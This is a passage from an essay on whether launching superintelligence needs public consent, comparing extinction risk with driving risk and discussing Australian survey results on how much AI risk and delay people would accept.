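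A majority also can't consent for the people it outvotes. Democracies impose risks on minorities, for instance through conscription, but they justify this by the fairness of the procedure and the need for a common decision. Häggström's vote would give a decision about superintelligence the same kind of legitimacy. That is much better than leaving the decision to a few executives, but weaker than a patient's own consent to treatment.

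Other proposals require both public approval and evidence of safety. Scher and colleagues cite a statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". Under this rule, the public could not authorize a dangerous launch even if it were willing to take the risk. The 166 experts who answered the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* generally agreed that several groups should share the job of setting limits for advanced AI, but disagreed about how to set them.

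Some philosophers replace actual consent with hypothetical consent. MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, argues that nobody can obtain actual consent for decisions that affect large numbers of people, and asks instead what a reasonable person would agree to. The answer depends on what counts as reasonable. John Harsanyi and John Rawls both imagined people choosing a society without knowing their own place in it. Harsanyi concluded that they would choose the highest expected utility, while Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. If Harsanyi is right, asking what people would agree to repeats the expected-value calculation, so consent provides no separate protection.

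### Is a few-percent risk different from driving?

Decker's point that drivers endanger others without permission applies to much of ordinary life. People might give someone the flu by talking to them, and a person who plays outside might even catch a disease that spreads and causes human extinction.

These examples refute an absolute right not to be put at risk. Such a right would let any resident of a town forbid everyone else to drive there, and people would block each other until they had what the encyclopedia calls "a society of stalemates". But Decker also needs to show that a few-percent risk of killing everyone is one of the exceptions to the right.

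The difference between AI risk and traffic risk is much larger for those who impose the risk than for those who bear it. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or one person in 6,700, which adds up to a risk of roughly 1 percent over a life of 73 years. For a potential victim, a 5 percent risk from AI is about five times as large. But if 1.5 billion drivers share the responsibility for road deaths, each causes 0.0008 expected deaths a year. A developer who launches a system with a 5 percent risk of extinction causes 400 million expected deaths, 500 billion times as many as a driver causes in a year.

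It is hard to say where on this scale a risk becomes unacceptable. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed that a moral tradition in which stealing a penny violates someone's rights has no natural threshold below which a harm stops counting, so a threshold for probability would be just as arbitrary. The encyclopedia suggests looking instead at the arrangement behind the risk. One person may endanger another by driving because the other may do the same in return. More generally, people may expose someone to a risk if everyone shares risks and benefits fairly and that person is better off as a result.

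Driving comes reasonably close to this standard. Even people without cars depend on ambulances and deliveries, and voters can demand stricter traffic laws when too many people die. Frontier AI development is much further from it. An ordinary person imposes no comparable risk on OpenAI, has little say over the rules it follows, and is not guaranteed a share of the rewards.

So the two risks differ in degree, but the arrangements that might justify them are fundamentally different. Governments could make those arrangements more alike by sharing the gains and giving the public a say, but they couldn't make extinction reversible. If the chance of extinction were small enough, none of this would matter and nobody would ask for consent.

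Decker relies on agreement himself. He bases his ethics on an imagined negotiation among everyone, and his case for AI development depends on his prediction that people would risk death for immortality. If they would refuse, his argument is much weaker.

### The people who die during a delay

Waiting for consent also imposes a choice on people who have not agreed to it. About 170,000 people die each day, and a delay would deprive some of them of treatments that AI might have provided. The old and the sick have the most to lose from waiting.

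This gives them a strong reason to vote for an early launch, but no authority to decide for everyone else. Bostrom's heart patient accepts the danger of surgery for themselves alone. A dying patient may reasonably choose an experimental drug with a 50 percent risk of death, but a doctor may not put the drug in the water supply, even though other dying patients would want it too. Launching superintelligence would likewise put everyone at risk, including people who haven't volunteered.

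The objection has more force against a demand for a large majority. If launching required 60 percent support and only 55 percent wanted it, the other 45 percent would get their way, and some people would die because of the delay. Häggström doesn't explain why delay should be the default. The best defense is probably the option value of waiting, which is a good reason for society as a whole but doesn't help someone who has a year to live.

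In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, a commenter complained that the surgery analogy ignored the patient's preferences. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an outsider can still analyze the trade-offs to inform it. He added that processes that are "not morally optimal or maximally legitimate" will probably settle the outcome for AI, so it is more useful to ask how the people involved should try to influence that outcome.

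He may well be right about how the decision will be made, and his answer is a fair defense of publishing the analysis. But a developer that launches without permission can't excuse itself by predicting that the process will be illegitimate, because it is part of that process.

### What Australians say they would accept

A survey by Michael Noetel's team gives some idea of how people might vote. For the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, 933 Australians answered questions about how much risk and delay they would tolerate. Noetel reports these results:

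| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How safe should AI be? | 94 percent expect it to be at least as safe as commercial aviation |
| Would you support a 10-year delay that cuts catastrophic risk from 5 to 0.5 percent? | 80 percent would |
| Would you support a 50-year delay? | A majority would |
| Would you accept a catastrophic risk in return for solving climate change and 20 more years of life? | Half would refuse even a 1 percent risk |

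The questions in the table are paraphrases. Noetel's article doesn't quote the original wording or explain how his team recruited the respondents. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) attributes the figures to a technical report dated November 26, 2025. If the sample was random, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

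The support for delay is striking because the delays are so long. If a catastrophe means that everyone dies, cutting the risk by 4.5 percentage points saves 360 million expected lives. At the present rate, about 630 million people would die of ordinary causes during a ten-year delay, and more than 3 billion during a 50-year one. The ten-year delay still saves more years of life than it loses, assuming as before that each person would lose 40 years to extinction and 10 to an ordinary death. The 50-year delay doesn't, if AI would have prevented all those ordinary deaths. Respondents who supported it may doubt that AI would do so, may care about humanity's survival for its own sake, or may not have considered what would be lost by waiting.

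The result on the 1 percent risk conflicts more directly with the lifespan models. Someone with 40 years left who accepts a 1 percent risk of death for 20 more years gains 19.4 years on average, yet half of the respondents rejected a similar deal that also included a solution to climate change. This counts against Decker's prediction, though he could answer that immortality is worth much more than 20 extra years. It partly supports Häggström, who expected the average person to refuse even a 1 percent risk for the chance to live to 1,000. If people voted the same way in a real referendum, a developer whose work carried a 1 percent risk could not get a solid majority even in Australia.

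But survey respondents don't have to live with their answers. Someone who supports a 50-year delay gives up no actual treatment by saying so, and may feel differently when a parent gets Alzheimer's disease. Many of those who refused a 1 percent risk presumably accept a similar lifetime risk on the roads, although that risk is spread over many trips and doesn't threaten everyone at once. People also handle small probabilities badly, as the experiment with "1 in X" answers showed, so a respondent may treat 1 percent and 0.01 percent as much the same.

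The answers could also depend heavily on the wording. One person might take "catastrophic" to mean extinction, and another a financial crash. The aviation question makes agreement likely, because few people would ask for a technology to be less safe than a plane. It is also unclear what that standard would mean for AI, which has no equivalent of a single flight. Noetel's comparison with crashing Dreamliners relies on the answer to that question, so it has the same problems.

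The questions about delay also specified the risk, so the answers show how respondents would react to a 5 percent risk. Many Australians may think the risk is much lower. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), only 25 percent of 3,543 adults said that AI presents a risk of human extinction within twenty years, up from 20 percent in 2023. An informed electorate of the kind Häggström wants would first have to settle this disagreement about the size of the risk.

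Other polls mostly ask about general attitudes, so they are a poor check on the Australian trade-offs. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports that almost two-thirds of Australians think AI is moving too fast and 46 percent think its risks outweigh its benefits, but the campaign exists to promote regulation. In the United States, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, polled 2,444 adults in April 2023 and estimated that 48 percent expected AI to do more good than harm. That poll is more than three years old, and someone who expects AI to do more good than harm could still refuse a 1 percent chance of catastrophe.
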